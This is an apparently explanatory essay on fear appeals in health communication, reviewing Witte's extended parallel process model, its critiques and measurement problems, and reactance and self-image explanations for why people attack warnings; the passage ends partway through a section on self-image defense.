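# Fear control and message derogation: how people react to threats that come without a remedy

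## What is a threat without efficacy?

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to move people to act against it. Health offices, insurers and road-safety campaigners have long relied on them, and psychologists have run experiments on them since the early 1950s. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes their usual structure as an account of the danger followed by advice on how to escape it. Witte observed that warnings about risk often lack the advice, which may be a key reason people react badly to them. The advice can also be missing from warnings outside public health, such as the warning that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity.

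Suppose a dermatologist tells a fair-skinned patient that skin cancer can kill, and that years of sunburn have put this patient at high risk. In one version, the doctor then recommends sunscreen, explaining that it lowers the risk, is sold at any pharmacy, and takes a minute to put on. In the other, the doctor ends the appointment without suggesting any way to reduce the risk.

Both versions raise perceived threat, which is how bad a person thinks the danger is (severity) and how likely they think it is to reach them (susceptibility). Writers can raise each separately. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) reproduces sample texts on breast cancer. One gives only the figure that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease, and another adds "You also run that risk!", which raises susceptibility without changing the figure. Other lines raise severity by stressing how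 many women die of the disease, or lower it by stressing how often doctors can cure it when they catch it early.

Only the sunscreen version addresses perceived efficacy, the belief that a recommended action works (response efficacy) and that one can carry it out (self-efficacy). A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. A smoker, for example, may be certain that quitting prevents lung cancer and equally certain of failing to quit. Some dangers are also too large for one person to remove. Sunscreen protects the person wearing it, but governments had to agree to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can avert the danger.

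The patient who buys sunscreen is engaged in danger control, which covers responses aimed at reducing the danger. Fear control covers responses aimed at reducing the fear, which leave the danger unchanged. A patient controlling fear might refuse to think about skin cancer and throw away the clinic's letters (defensive avoidance), dismiss the warning as exaggerated or manipulative (message derogation), or decide that the doctor is incompetent or earns a commission on the creams (source derogation). Reactance can look similar, but it is the anger and counterargument triggered when someone senses that a message is meant to limit their freedom. A patient who loves the beach might feel it without being frightened.

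Researchers do not always distinguish between these labels. Tannenbaum and colleagues, describing the older theories, place derogation under defensive avoidance. Witte treats feeling manipulated as reactance, and reactance as fear control. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, which draws on 16 focus groups, coded a response as fear control if the speaker denied the warning's validity, saw manipulative intent in it or dismissed the credibility of its source. Coders who follow such rules will count any disagreement as fear control, but a patient may call a doctor's figures exaggerated out of terror or because they have looked the figures up.

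### Three ways for efficacy to be missing

A warning that leaves out efficacy, as when the dermatologist describes only the danger, does not necessarily make the patient feel helpless. According to Witte, people who get no information about a remedy rely on past experience and prior beliefs, and most patients have heard of sunscreen. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) gave an online Red Cross course on preventing chronic disease to 230 people in Mexico and Chile, all with at least one unhealthy habit. One group saw only videos about the damage that their own habits do. Two other groups also got practical advice, such as how to do squats and how to recognise a serving of vegetables. The researchers found no significant differences between the versions. With 67 to 84 people in a group, they could easily have missed a small effect.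 A simpler explanation is that adults already know exercise is good for them, so the threat-only version was probably not a threat without efficacy to the people who watched it.

Leaving out the remedy matters more when people don't already have one in mind. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities reassured the public that reactors in their own countries were safe. Witte quotes a poll taken near two French nuclear sites, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened.

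A warning can also include a claim that no remedy works. A dermatologist might tell a patient that the damage is done and no cream will undo it. The patient has then received information about efficacy, though it is bad, and can dispute it like any other medical opinion.

Some people believe that nothing will work, whatever anyone tells them. Witte's example is a person who thinks about skin cancer that "it's too late for me". This patient may keep believing this even after a doctor clearly recommends sunscreen. The patient would then perceive no efficacy, even though a researcher reading the transcript would find plenty of it.

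The theories concern what people believe, but experimenters control only what a message contains. Tannenbaum and colleagues, for instance, sort fear appeals by whether they include an efficacy statement, which assures the audience that they can perform the recommended action or that it will have good results. If adding such a statement makes little difference, efficacy may not matter much, or the statement may have barely changed people's beliefs about it.

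### From dental hygiene to protection motivation

The argument began with an experiment by Janis and Feshbach (1953), reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*. They prepared three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on tooth decay, with the same speaker, facts and advice on oral hygiene. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate one described those dangers matter-of-factly, and the minimal one rarely mentioned them. The subjects were 200 Connecticut high-school students, including a control group that heard a talk about the human eye instead (Boster and Mongeau, 1984, *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*). Students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, straight after it and a week later.

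The students followed the advice most after the minimal lecture. The strong lecture produced no significant change in how they cared for their teeth. When the researchers presented counterpropaganda a week later, the minimal group resisted it best. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* (Stuteville, 1970) reports that the strong group easily accepted claims that the original message was false. The students learned the facts equally well from all three versions, so the frightened ones had evidently paid attention.

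Janis and Feshbach proposed that strong fear leaves a tension that the reassuring advice does not fully relieve, which motivates people to ignore the threat or play it down. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they also recognised aggression towards the communicator, probably expressed by rejecting the arguments, as a reaction to topics that arouse anxiety. Their data on this point are mixed. The strong-fear group found the lecture more interesting and of higher quality than the other groups did, but also disliked it most and complained most about its content.

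The experiment is a poor test of a threat without a remedy because the advice never varied, though it is often the first evidence cited that frightening people backfires. Stuteville also offered a simpler explanation for the students' resistance: they knew that bad dental hygiene rarely leads to the consequences described in the lecture. Beck and Frankel, whose 1981 argument Boster and Mongeau summarise, thought instead that the strong lecture depicted a danger beyond control. If they were right, the students lacked a sense of efficacy even though the lecture offered a remedy, because the same toothbrush seems less effective against a worse disease. The experiment's design gives no way to tell which explanation is correct.

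Other experiments soon suggested otherwise. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, found that fear improved attitudes towards tetanus shots and strengthened people's intentions to get one. Whether they got the shot depended on having a specific plan of action. Some fear was also necessary, but more fear did not lead more people to get the shot.

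In 1967, Janis tried to fit the conflicting results onto one curve. Under his curvilinear hypothesis, persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls. Slightly worried people dismiss the warning with blanket reassurances, while very frightened people become so preoccupied with the threat that they deny it or detach themselves from it. The position of the peak depends on the person, the topic and the source, so Janis ended up with a family of curves. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an experimenter can place a study on whichever side of the peak matches its result.

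Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the downward half of Janis's curve in experiments that compared several levels of fear. Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, object that such experiments compare frightened people with calmer people, whereas the older theory behind the curve concerned fear rising and then falling within one person. When they reanalysed data on a message about flu vaccination, the shape of that rise and fall did predict persuasion. If they are right, persuasion depends heavily on whether fear subsides, and a workable remedy is the obvious way to reduce it. But Janis's curve plots persuasion against the amount of fear and doesn't include the remedy as a separate variable.

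Leventhal's parallel response model of 1970 shifted the focus from how much fear people feel to what they do about it. In danger control, a person looks for ways to deal with the threat. In fear control, the person tries to quiet the fear itself. The two processes are separate but can interfere with each other. For example, the dermatologist's patient might book a skin check and drink that same evening to calm down, but might then drink enough to miss the appointment.

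Leventhal did not specify when one process would dominate the other, and scholars have drawn contradictory predictions from his model. Shen and Dillard take it to mean that the most frightened people will be the most likely to reject a message. Leventhal himself, in a passage that Boster and Mongeau quote, expected that "for the most part there will be positive associations between fear and persuasion". In 1974, Sternthal and Craig derived from it an upside-down U relationship between fear and persuasion. Boster and Mongeau concluded that the model was unfalsifiable because it was compatible with every possible result. That seems a fair criticism of the model as it stood, though the distinction between the two processes outlasted it.

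Rogers (1975) was more exact. In protection motivation theory, three judgements multiply to give a person's drive to protect themselves:

protection motivation = severity × probability of harm × efficacy of the response

On a scale from 0 to 1, a patient who rates severity at 0.9, probability at 0.5 and sunscreen's efficacy at 0.8 has a motivation of 0.36, the product of the three. If efficacy drops to zero, so does motivation, however severe the threat. Rogers added self-efficacy to the theory in 1983, and Maddux and Rogers (1983) tested the combined model in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* on 153 undergraduate smokers. The smokers read invented essays that varied the probability and seriousness of smoking's effects, the effectiveness of quitting and the reader's ability to quit.

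The multiplication implies that a warning without a remedy has no effect. The patient becomes no more or less likely to take precautions, and has no reason to turn on the doctor. Demirtaş-Madran (2021), in *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, notes that the theory allows for "maladaptive responses", but the examples are heavy drinking and skipped check-ups, which keep a person at risk but do not explain why anyone would call a warning a lie. Witte (1992), in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, argued that existing theories could not account for warnings that backfire, and combined Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's ingredients in the extended parallel process model. In this model, fear control takes over once perceived threat outweighs perceived efficacy.

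### Measuring the effect

Researchers usually report the effect of a fear appeal as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the group's average. Suppose one group of patients hears a frightening warning about skin cancer, another hears a bland talk on skin care, and everyone then rates from 0 to 100 how firmly they intend to wear sunscreen. If the first group averages 56, the second averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d = (56 − 50) / 20 = 0.3.

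A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. At 0.3 the groups overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average frightened patient has a stronger intention to wear sunscreen than about 62% of the other group. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the average effect of fear appeals at almost the same size, 0.29. If the frightened group had averaged 46 instead, d would be −0.2, and the warning would have backfired.

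The same patients could also be asked how much the doctor exaggerated. The frightened group might average 60 against 50 for the others, a d of 0.5, and still intend to buy more sunscreen than they do. Janis and Feshbach's students, who praised the strong lecture's quality while complaining about its content, are an early hint that people can respond in both ways at once. Researchers who measure only intentions will miss the contempt, and if they measure only contempt, they may wrongly conclude that the warning failed. A warning without a remedy therefore raises two questions, whether it fails to persuade and whether it provokes attacks on the message and whoever sent it.

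## How does the extended parallel process model explain rejection of a warning?

Leventhal had not specified when fear control would take over, and Witte's 1992 model was meant to do so. Witte also wanted it to explain why persuasion had risen steadily with threat in some experiments and risen then fallen in others, and why the warning had backfired in still others.

### From threat to efficacy

People judge the threat first. Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, stress that a threat counts as high only when severity and susceptibility are both high. Their example is a musical for women in rural Bangladesh, which Roberto helped to design and which urged those with breast problems to go for a free cancer screening. A woman in the audience may believe that breast cancer kills and still feel sure that she will never have it. She then has no reason to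 think about the screening, so it makes no difference whether she believes it works. Witte calls this "no response".

Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, so efficacy should have been high, but few people responded. People assumed their own homes had less radon than average, and they underestimated how serious radon was. Those who thought it was probably a serious problem in their own home were more inclined to test.

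People who do feel threatened then judge efficacy. A patient who believes both that sunscreen works and that they will manage to use it moves into danger control, while one who doubts either moves into fear control. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

The extended parallel process model implies that someone who finds a danger implausible is not in fear control. Suppose two patients both call the dermatologist's figures exaggerated, one to quiet their terror and the other because they never believed them. Only the terrified patient is controlling fear and would benefit from hearing that sunscreen works. The unconvinced patient needs better evidence that the risk is real. The model also implies that the unconvinced patient will ignore the warning. It can't readily explain why that patient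 would write an angry letter to the clinic instead, because it links attacks of that kind to fear.

The terrified patient and the unconvinced patient are hard to tell apart by their behavior, since neither buys sunscreen. Ferrara and colleagues credit the model with distinguishing them, whereas earlier theories had put everyone who ignored the advice into a single group. A questionnaire after the appointment may not help much, because the terrified patient, having denied the risk, will now rate it as low, just as the unconvinced patient does. A researcher would have to measure the fear before the patient had denied the risk.

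### The critical point

Witte defines the critical point as the level at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Suppose that both are scored from 0 to 30, and that a patient's confidence in sunscreen stays at 20. A mild warning produces a perceived threat of 12, well below efficacy. A stronger warning that produces 18 gives the patient more reason to act, and threat is still below efficacy. At 24, threat exceeds efficacy, and the patient gives up on sunscreen and starts managing their fear.

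When efficacy is moderate, acceptance of the warning rises with threat and later falls, as in Janis's curve. If efficacy is high enough, threat never exceeds it and acceptance keeps rising. If people believe that nothing works, threat exceeds efficacy from the start, and making the warning more frightening only strengthens the rejection. The model elegantly reconciles the older experiments. With it, a researcher could also in principle predict where Janis's movable peak will fall, provided that they can measure both threat and efficacy and know how to compare them.

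Witte thought the model also described reactions to large technological hazards. She suggested that people dread nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste, and believe they can do little about them. Someone living next to a reactor might deny that an accident could happen, ignore the reactor, or join an angry protest. It is odd to count the protest as fear control, since a protest that closed the reactor would remove the danger. Witte's account of whom frightened people attack also shifts within the chapter. In one passage they lash out at whoever seems to be producing the threat, in another at a communicator whose techniques seem blatantly manipulative, and in a third at officials who have withheld information, though someone who was not frightened might be angry with those officials too.

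### What fear does that perceived threat does not

Perceived threat is a thought, such as "I could get this disease and it could kill me". Fear is the emotion that may accompany it. Witte proposed that fear leads people to reject a message, whereas thoughts about threat and efficacy lead them to accept it. Fear can still help a warning, but only indirectly. According to the summary in *The Fear Management Model* (Han, 2016), a frightened person with high efficacy may come to take the threat more seriously, and that judgement then motivates action. Witte also expected fear and perceived threat to reinforce each other.

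These propositions are harder to confirm than the popular version of the theory, which is that scaring people without offering a remedy backfires. To confirm the model, a researcher would need to show that a warning without a remedy failed, and also that fear itself, separately from the belief that the danger is serious, is associated with avoidance or attacks on the message.

Witte's early tests used AIDS-prevention messages for students. Extracts in the Communication Initiative's *Use of Fear Appeals in Public Health Campaigns and in Patient/Provider Encounters* show how she varied the threat. In the mild version, the patient in a case study is a 35-year-old male prostitute in London with fatigue and a rash. In the severe version, the patient is a heterosexual 19-year-old man at the readers' university with bleeding sores all over his body. A separate passage covers how well condoms work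 and how easy they are to use.

Witte published the first test of the model in 1994. She had predicted that people who perceived little efficacy would feel more fear, but Han reports that fear was no higher in the low-efficacy group and no more strongly linked to perceived threat. Han also cites the 1994 results as showing too little evidence of a direct link between fear and acceptance of the message. This is less of a problem for the model, since Witte had given fear only an indirect role in acceptance.

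The result on efficacy is harder for the model to explain. In Witte's account, high threat and low efficacy together heighten fear, which sets off the defensive reactions. If low efficacy does not heighten fear, some other step has to connect a missing remedy with rejection. Perhaps people without a remedy feel the same fear but cannot get rid of it. Testing that would mean measuring fear several times, as Shen and Dillard recommended, because a single measurement after the message would not show whether the fear lasted. According to Han, later papers on the model stopped mentioning the feedback between fear and threat.

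### Scoring two readers

Health workers can use Witte's Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, a questionnaire reproduced by The Communication Initiative, to find out which process dominates in an audience before they write to it. The questionnaire has six statements about efficacy, such as "I can easily use condoms to prevent HIV/AIDS infection", and six about threat. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so the efficacy and threat totals each range from 6 to 30. The health worker then subtracts the threat total from the efficacy total. A positive result indicates danger control, and a negative one indicates fear control. Witte advises sending people with negative scores messages about efficacy only, because they are already too scared.

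Suppose two people read the same leaflet on skin cancer and both score 27 on threat. One is confident about sunscreen and scores 28 on efficacy. The other thinks it is too late and scores 12.

confident reader: 28 − 27 = +1

hopeless reader: 12 − 27 = −15

The model predicts that a reader who is confident of being able to reduce the danger will buy sunscreen, while a reader who feels hopeless will avoid the subject or dismiss the leaflet. Both readers agree about the danger, so only perceived efficacy can explain their different responses.

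The subtraction works less well for other readers. Someone who considers skin cancer trivial might score 8 on threat and 9 on efficacy, which also gives +1, though Witte's theory puts this person in the no-response group. Lucy Popova, a tobacco researcher, criticised the score in 2012 because it captures only the difference between threat and efficacy, not whether both are high or both are low, according to Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014) in *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*.

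The scale handles a reader who finds the danger implausible even less well. Three of the threat statements concern severity and three concern susceptibility. This reader might strongly agree that skin cancer would be terrible (15 points) and strongly disagree that they could ever get it (3 points), for a total of 18. If they are lukewarm about sunscreen and score 15 on efficacy, subtracting threat from efficacy gives −3. The scale then indicates fear control in a person who feels no fear and who, on Ferrara and colleagues' reading of the model, isn't threatened. Anyone using the scale to separate frightened people from unconvinced ones would first have to look at susceptibility on its own.

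Witte's 1995 chapter uses a different version of the formula, which standardises both totals before subtracting. Each score then shows how far a person is from their group's average. Suppose that readers of the leaflet average 22 on threat with a standard deviation of 4, and 26 on efficacy with a standard deviation of 2. The confident reader is then 1.25 standard deviations above average on threat and 1 above average on efficacy. The difference is −0.25, which puts the confident reader in fear control even though their answers have not changed.

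Differences between standardised scores always average zero across the group, so the formula will usually put about half of any audience in fear control, however frightened its members are. In Witte's first pilot study, it placed 20 students in danger control and 19 in fear control. In the second, it placed 78 in danger control and 67 in fear control. Such scores can rank people within an audience, but they can't establish that anyone has passed the critical point.

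Han doubts that subtracting threat from efficacy, or the reverse, means anything, because they remain different kinds of thing even after standardising removes their units. The objection seems right if the formula is meant to describe what happens in someone's head, since nobody has shown that a point of agreement with "skin cancer is extremely harmful" balances a point of agreement with "sunscreen works". The formula could still be useful as a crude index if it predicted behaviour well.

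### How well the score predicts

Witte tried the standardised formula on 40 students and then on 146, of whom 115 came back after six weeks to report what they had done. All the students read an AIDS-prevention message. Nearly everyone in earlier trials had rated AIDS as extremely serious, so she measured severity by asking students to rank it among other ways to die, including drowning, burning and torture.

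In the smaller study, students with positive scores had better attitudes towards condoms (5.06 against 4.24) and showed less defensive avoidance (1.77 against 2.36). They also felt less manipulated, but this difference was not significant. In the larger study, students with positive scores again had better attitudes (5.59 against 5.08), but the groups did not differ significantly in intentions, behaviour or any of the three fear control measures. Witte presented the results as preliminary and acknowledged that the statistical support was weak.

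The evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the measures overlap. Witte sorted the students partly by whether they thought condoms prevent AIDS. In the larger study, she then measured their attitudes by asking whether condoms were safe and effective, so some difference between the groups was almost guaranteed. In the smaller study, defensive avoidance was measured by asking students how far the message had made them want to protect themselves. A low answer could equally mean that they were avoiding a frightening topic or that the message had bored them.

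In the larger study, the result on the measure closest to message derogation was the opposite of what the model predicts, though the difference was not significant. Witte asked students whether the message was distorted, overblown, exaggerated, boring or overstated, and the danger control group agreed slightly more than the fear control group (2.39 against 2.14). Witte suggested afterwards that people who already protect themselves may play down further messages because they don't need them. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, calling a warning exaggerated can be a sign of either danger control or fear control.

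Gould and colleagues gave the unstandardised scale to 121 Aboriginal smokers in New South Wales and classified 102 of them (84%) as being in fear control. These people should have had little intention of quitting, yet 63 of the 102 firmly intended to, and a negative score was associated with a stronger intention to quit. The score was also unrelated to denial and avoidance. Gould and colleagues attribute the anomaly to the smokers' high perceived threat, which pushed most scores below zero. This implies that zero was the wrong dividing line for this group.

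Splitting the smokers into high and low groups on threat and efficacy worked better than subtracting one score from the other. The 54 smokers with high threat and high efficacy were more likely to intend to quit, as the model predicts. The model also predicts fear control among the 39 with high threat and low efficacy, but they showed no significant sign of it. Fear control appeared instead among the 19 with low threat and low efficacy, who should have been indifferent under the model. Fifteen of them scored high on denial and avoidance.

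### Popova's critique

Popova reviewed the whole research literature on the model in *The Extended Parallel Process Model: Illuminating the Gaps in Research* (2012). The encyclopedia article *Extended parallel process model* cites that review for the conclusions that researchers had not settled how to measure some of the model's key constructs and that not all of the model's hypotheses had empirical support. The most damaging gap concerns two thresholds the model needs: the level of threat at which people start to think about efficacy, and the level at which they switch to fear control. According to Han, Popova found that no one had ever measured either.

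Witte accepted that the critical point probably varies with the topic, the population and the individual, which makes it difficult to locate before an experiment. A health office cannot look up how frightened smokers in New South Wales may become before they stop listening, and would have to infer it from who stopped listening. Witte's questionnaire was meant to solve this problem by setting the critical point at a score of zero, but Gould and colleagues' study of smokers shows what happens when that score is wrong.

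If the thresholds can move, the model can explain many different results. If a frightening leaflet increases sunscreen sales, efficacy must have exceeded threat. If sales fall, threat must have exceeded efficacy. If they stay the same, the leaflet may have been too mild to register, or it may have caused fear control that the sales figures didn't reveal. Gould and colleagues reason this way about the 19 smokers who showed denial despite low threat. They argue that the threat, "although classed as low here", must have been high enough to produce denial. They could be right, since they divided the smokers at the median, which was 4 out of 5 for threat, and some of those classed as low were probably fairly worried. But the model would have fitted just as well if those smokers had shown indifference instead of denial.

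The model also lets individual differences influence perceived threat and perceived efficacy. Han lists many traits that researchers have tried, from anxiety and sensation seeking to cultural orientation and the Big Five personality dimensions. With so many candidates, researchers can usually find one that accounts for an unexpected result.

Witte's model makes predictions that can fail, so it would be too harsh to call it unfalsifiable, as Boster and Mongeau had called Leventhal's. When experimenters vary threat and efficacy separately, her model predicts that only people with high threat and high efficacy should follow the advice, and that the other three combinations should do about equally badly. A simple additive model predicts instead that raising either threat or efficacy helps somewhat, and as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge, the additive model fitted the pooled evidence better.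 The 1994 result on fear also went against Witte's model. Researchers can explain away such failures when they leave the thresholds unmeasured and decide after the fact which side of them people were on.

The theory is also unclear about how threat and efficacy combine. Han points out that Witte, following Rogers, described them as multiplying to influence outcomes, while her diagnostic formula subtracts one from the other. If they multiply, more threat always increases motivation as long as efficacy is above zero, but if one is subtracted from the other, more threat always brings a person closer to fear control. Witte could reply that the product describes how strongly people pursue danger control and the difference describes when they abandon it, but then the model needs both formulas and a rule for when each applies.

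### Replies and revisions

Defenders of the model reasonably criticise the quality of its tests. *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* reports that in nearly 70 years, as few as six studies had varied threat and efficacy independently, assigned people to conditions at random and measured their subsequent behaviour. Many of the model's apparent failures and successes therefore come from designs that could not have tested it properly. Surveys continue to produce favourable results. For example, *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (Roberto, Zhou and Lu, 2021) supported the danger control hypotheses in a study of social distancing.

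In *Fear appeals and persuasion*, Maloney, Lapinski and Witte reviewed the research against standard criteria for judging theories, including how well the data agree with the predictions, and described how later findings had extended the model. Witte went further on the model's twentieth anniversary. In a passage that Han quotes, she conceded that its "major flaw" was a "heavy focus on cognition", although her 1992 paper had promised to put the fear back into fear appeals. She also called for more work on fear control.

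Ferrara and colleagues describe one revision of Witte's model, the risk perception attitude framework, which Rimal and Real proposed in 2003. It starts from the beliefs people already hold rather than from a message, and sorts people into four groups: responsive (high risk, high efficacy), avoidant (high risk, low efficacy), proactive (low risk, high efficacy) and indifferent (low risk, low efficacy). In Malawi, efficacy altered the link between perceived risk of HIV and the intention to stay monogamous, as the framework predicts, but not the link between perceived risk and the intention to use condoms.

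Ferrara and colleagues' work in Namibia exposed a different limitation. A pregnant woman in a focus group there said that she would rather her baby died than take the medicine that prevents a mother from passing on HIV. She was afraid that taking the drug and feeding her baby formula would make them both outcasts; cost and access were not the obstacle. She might have agreed on Witte's scale that the medicine worked and that she could take it, but the original model has no separate place for a threat that comes from the remedy itself. Smith, Ferrara and Witte later added stigma to the model in a study of 400 people living near a Namibian mission hospital.

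Han's revision deals with the subtraction problem by comparing two kinds of efficacy: the efficacy people think they have and "desired efficacy", the amount of control they want over the danger. Hope raises desired efficacy and so helps determine how people respond. Han also argues from neuroscience that people process threat and efficacy at the same time, although the threat signal arrives sooner, whereas Witte's model, despite its name, has them in sequence. He offers fourteen propositions for future experiments to test.

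Jiyeon So's extended version of the model, published in 2013, is the revision that bears most directly on rejection. In Witte's model, a person who finds that threat exceeds efficacy goes into fear control. So's version adds an intermediate stage, in which the person may look for more information and judge their efficacy again, perhaps several times, before giving up. People who habitually monitor threats are especially likely to do this. A patient who hears a frightening diagnosis with no advice might spend the evening reading about skin cancer, learn about sunscreen and regular skin checks, and end up in danger control. Han infers that some of what researchers have recorded as fear control may be a passing state in people who are still looking for a remedy. Researchers who surveyed this patient in the waiting room would record that the warning had failed, but they might not if they waited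 a week.

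## Why would a frightened person attack the message or the messenger?

A patient who leaves the dermatologist frightened and without advice can respond without hostility, by searching for a remedy, as in So's version of the model, or by trying to forget about skin cancer. Other patients call the warning nonsense or the doctor a fraud, and a theory of rejection has to explain why. They may want relief from fear, but they may also be resisting an order, protecting their view of themselves as sensible people, or giving an honest opinion of a warning that seems exaggerated. Who attacks, and what they attack, should differ depending on the motive, and a remedy would not address every motive.

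### Relief from fear

Someone in fear control can relieve the fear by concluding that the warning is false. A patient who believes the doctor has the figures wrong no longer feels in danger or sees a need to act. Insulting the doctor helps only if it supports that belief, so deciding that the doctor is incompetent gives the patient a reason to relax, but deciding that the doctor is rude does not.

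In 1986 Jemmott, Ditto and Croyle tested students for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had invented. Those who tested positive rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than those who tested negative did. Kunda (1990) pointed out that fear isn't needed to explain these ratings. Students tend to assume that they are healthier than average, so a positive result gives them some reason to doubt the test.

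That explanation works less well for an experiment by Morris and Swann (1996), described in *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (Sherman, Nelson and Steele, 2000). Some students watched a video in which young people with AIDS made emotional appeals. Virgins who saw it rated their own risk of HIV higher than virgins who had not, but sexually experienced students, who were at greater risk, rated theirs lower if they had seen it.

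*Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012) summarises a similar result from an experiment by Brown and a colleague, in which smokers who saw booklets with highly distressing pictures, such as a gangrenous foot, rated their own risk lower and the booklets worse than smokers who saw milder pictures. However, in the averages the paper reprints, the distressing booklet has the higher evaluation score, perhaps because the original scale ran in the opposite direction.

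Frightened people can also make themselves feel better in gentler ways, such as joking. *Tips from Former Smokers*, a 2012 American campaign, prompted thousands of responses on Twitter. *LMFAO! Humor as a response to fear* (2017) analysed 14,281 tweets that its coders had classed as fear control, and most of them were jokes. Some of the people joking may never have been frightened, since a tweet doesn't reveal that. But if the classification is even roughly right, the wish to relieve fear explains why people do something about it, but not why they would choose to attack the message or the messenger.

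### Resistance to being told what to do

Reactance theory, which Brehm proposed in 1966, explains why people might attack a message or its source. It holds that people believe they are free to act, think and feel in certain ways, and that anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise threatens it. The more they value the threatened freedom, the stronger their urge to restore it. A student who sees a message against drinking can restore the freedom directly by going out drinking. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes indirect ways, which include liking alcohol more, denying that heavy drinking is a problem and derogating whoever sent the message.

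Source derogation has a clearer purpose in reactance than in fear relief. A doctor who orders a patient off the beach threatens the patient's freedom, and the patient can regain some of it by refusing to respect the doctor, even while believing everything the doctor says about skin cancer.

For decades researchers inferred reactance only from its supposed effects. Brehm and Brehm wrote in 1981 that "we cannot measure reactance directly", and experimenters treated source derogation, among other things, as a sign of it. Explaining derogation by reactance was therefore circular, because the derogation was also the evidence for reactance.

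Dillard and Shen (2005) tested what reactance consists of in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. They varied how strongly a message threatened readers' freedom, then compared four models of how the threat affects readers' attitudes. Reactance might consist of counterarguments alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, or both so intertwined that their effects cannot be separated. The intertwined model fitted best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally. Rains and Turner (2007) added a fifth model, in which anger comes first and produces the counterarguments, but the intertwined model still fitted better. It also fitted best when Rains (2013) pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants.

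To measure reactance using Dillard and Shen's method, researchers ask readers how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Readers also write down what they were thinking. Coders split the text into single thoughts, remove feelings and irrelevant remarks, and count the negative thoughts that remain. Bad grammar or an ugly font can also produce anger and negative thoughts, so careful researchers use statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me" to check that readers felt their freedom was threatened.

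Forceful wording, such as "you must", is the best-documented trigger of reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found a correlation of 0.20 between the two, equivalent to a d of about 0.4 for groups of equal size. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 10,658 participants and found results broadly in line with reactance theory, though they varied considerably between studies.

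Demands seem to provoke people more reliably than bad news does. In the same 33 studies, messages that stressed what people lose by ignoring advice provoked no more reactance than messages that stressed what they gain by following it (a correlation of −0.02, from only 12 effect sizes), even though Reynolds-Tylus notes that messages about losses tend to arouse more fear. This evidence is only indirect, since most such messages are far from terrifying.

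If people get angry because a message threatens their freedom, a remedy can make hostility worse when a doctor delivers it as an order. Shen (2015) gave students messages about skin cancer that recommended either one precaution, such as sunscreen, or a choice between sunscreen and protective clothing. Students with a choice felt less threat to their freedom and less reactance. Pavey et al. (2021) found that telling people not to do something provoked more reactance than telling them to do something, especially when the request came from an authoritative source. Some experimenters have tried adding a line such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself", with mixed results.

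Reactance theory predicts little hostility towards a warning that contains no advice, because it demands nothing of people, while the fear-relief explanation predicts a lot. This difference offers a way to test the two explanations, but the results in *Examining Mechanisms Underlying Fear-Control in the Extended Parallel Process Model* (Quick, LaVoie and colleagues, 2018) did not clearly support either. Participants saw print advertisements about hearing loss from noise and about a fictional virus. On both topics, advertisements with stronger efficacy information made readers feel less threat to their freedom, perhaps because people resent a demand less when they can easily meet it. Readers who felt that threat reported more reactance, and those with more reactance were more dismissive of the message.

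On the topic of hearing loss, more frightened readers felt a greater threat to their freedom, which gives some support to Witte's view of reactance as a kind of fear control. But on both topics, more frightened readers also had more favourable attitudes, so fear was evidently not enough to turn people against the advice.

A warning can make people angry and still work. Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016), in *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, asked smokers in four countries how angry, annoyed and irritated the warnings on cigarette packs made them. According to Moussaoui and colleagues, the angrier smokers were slightly more likely to try to quit. Smokers may have directed some of that anger at themselves or at the cigarettes, since they were asked only how they felt while looking at the warnings.

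### Defending one's self-image

A warning about skin cancer also implies that people who have spent twenty summers on the beach have been foolish. This gives them a motive to find fault with the warning, even if nobody is telling them what to do. In 1965 Kassarjian and Cohen found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. But as Kunda observes, smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before they heard of the report.

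Kunda tried to rule out such prior beliefs as an explanation in a 1987 experiment. Men and women read an article linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, a breast condition that the literature of the time treated as a precursor to cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers among the men showed no such difference, though they presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine as the women. The gap among the women appeared only when the article described the risk as serious.

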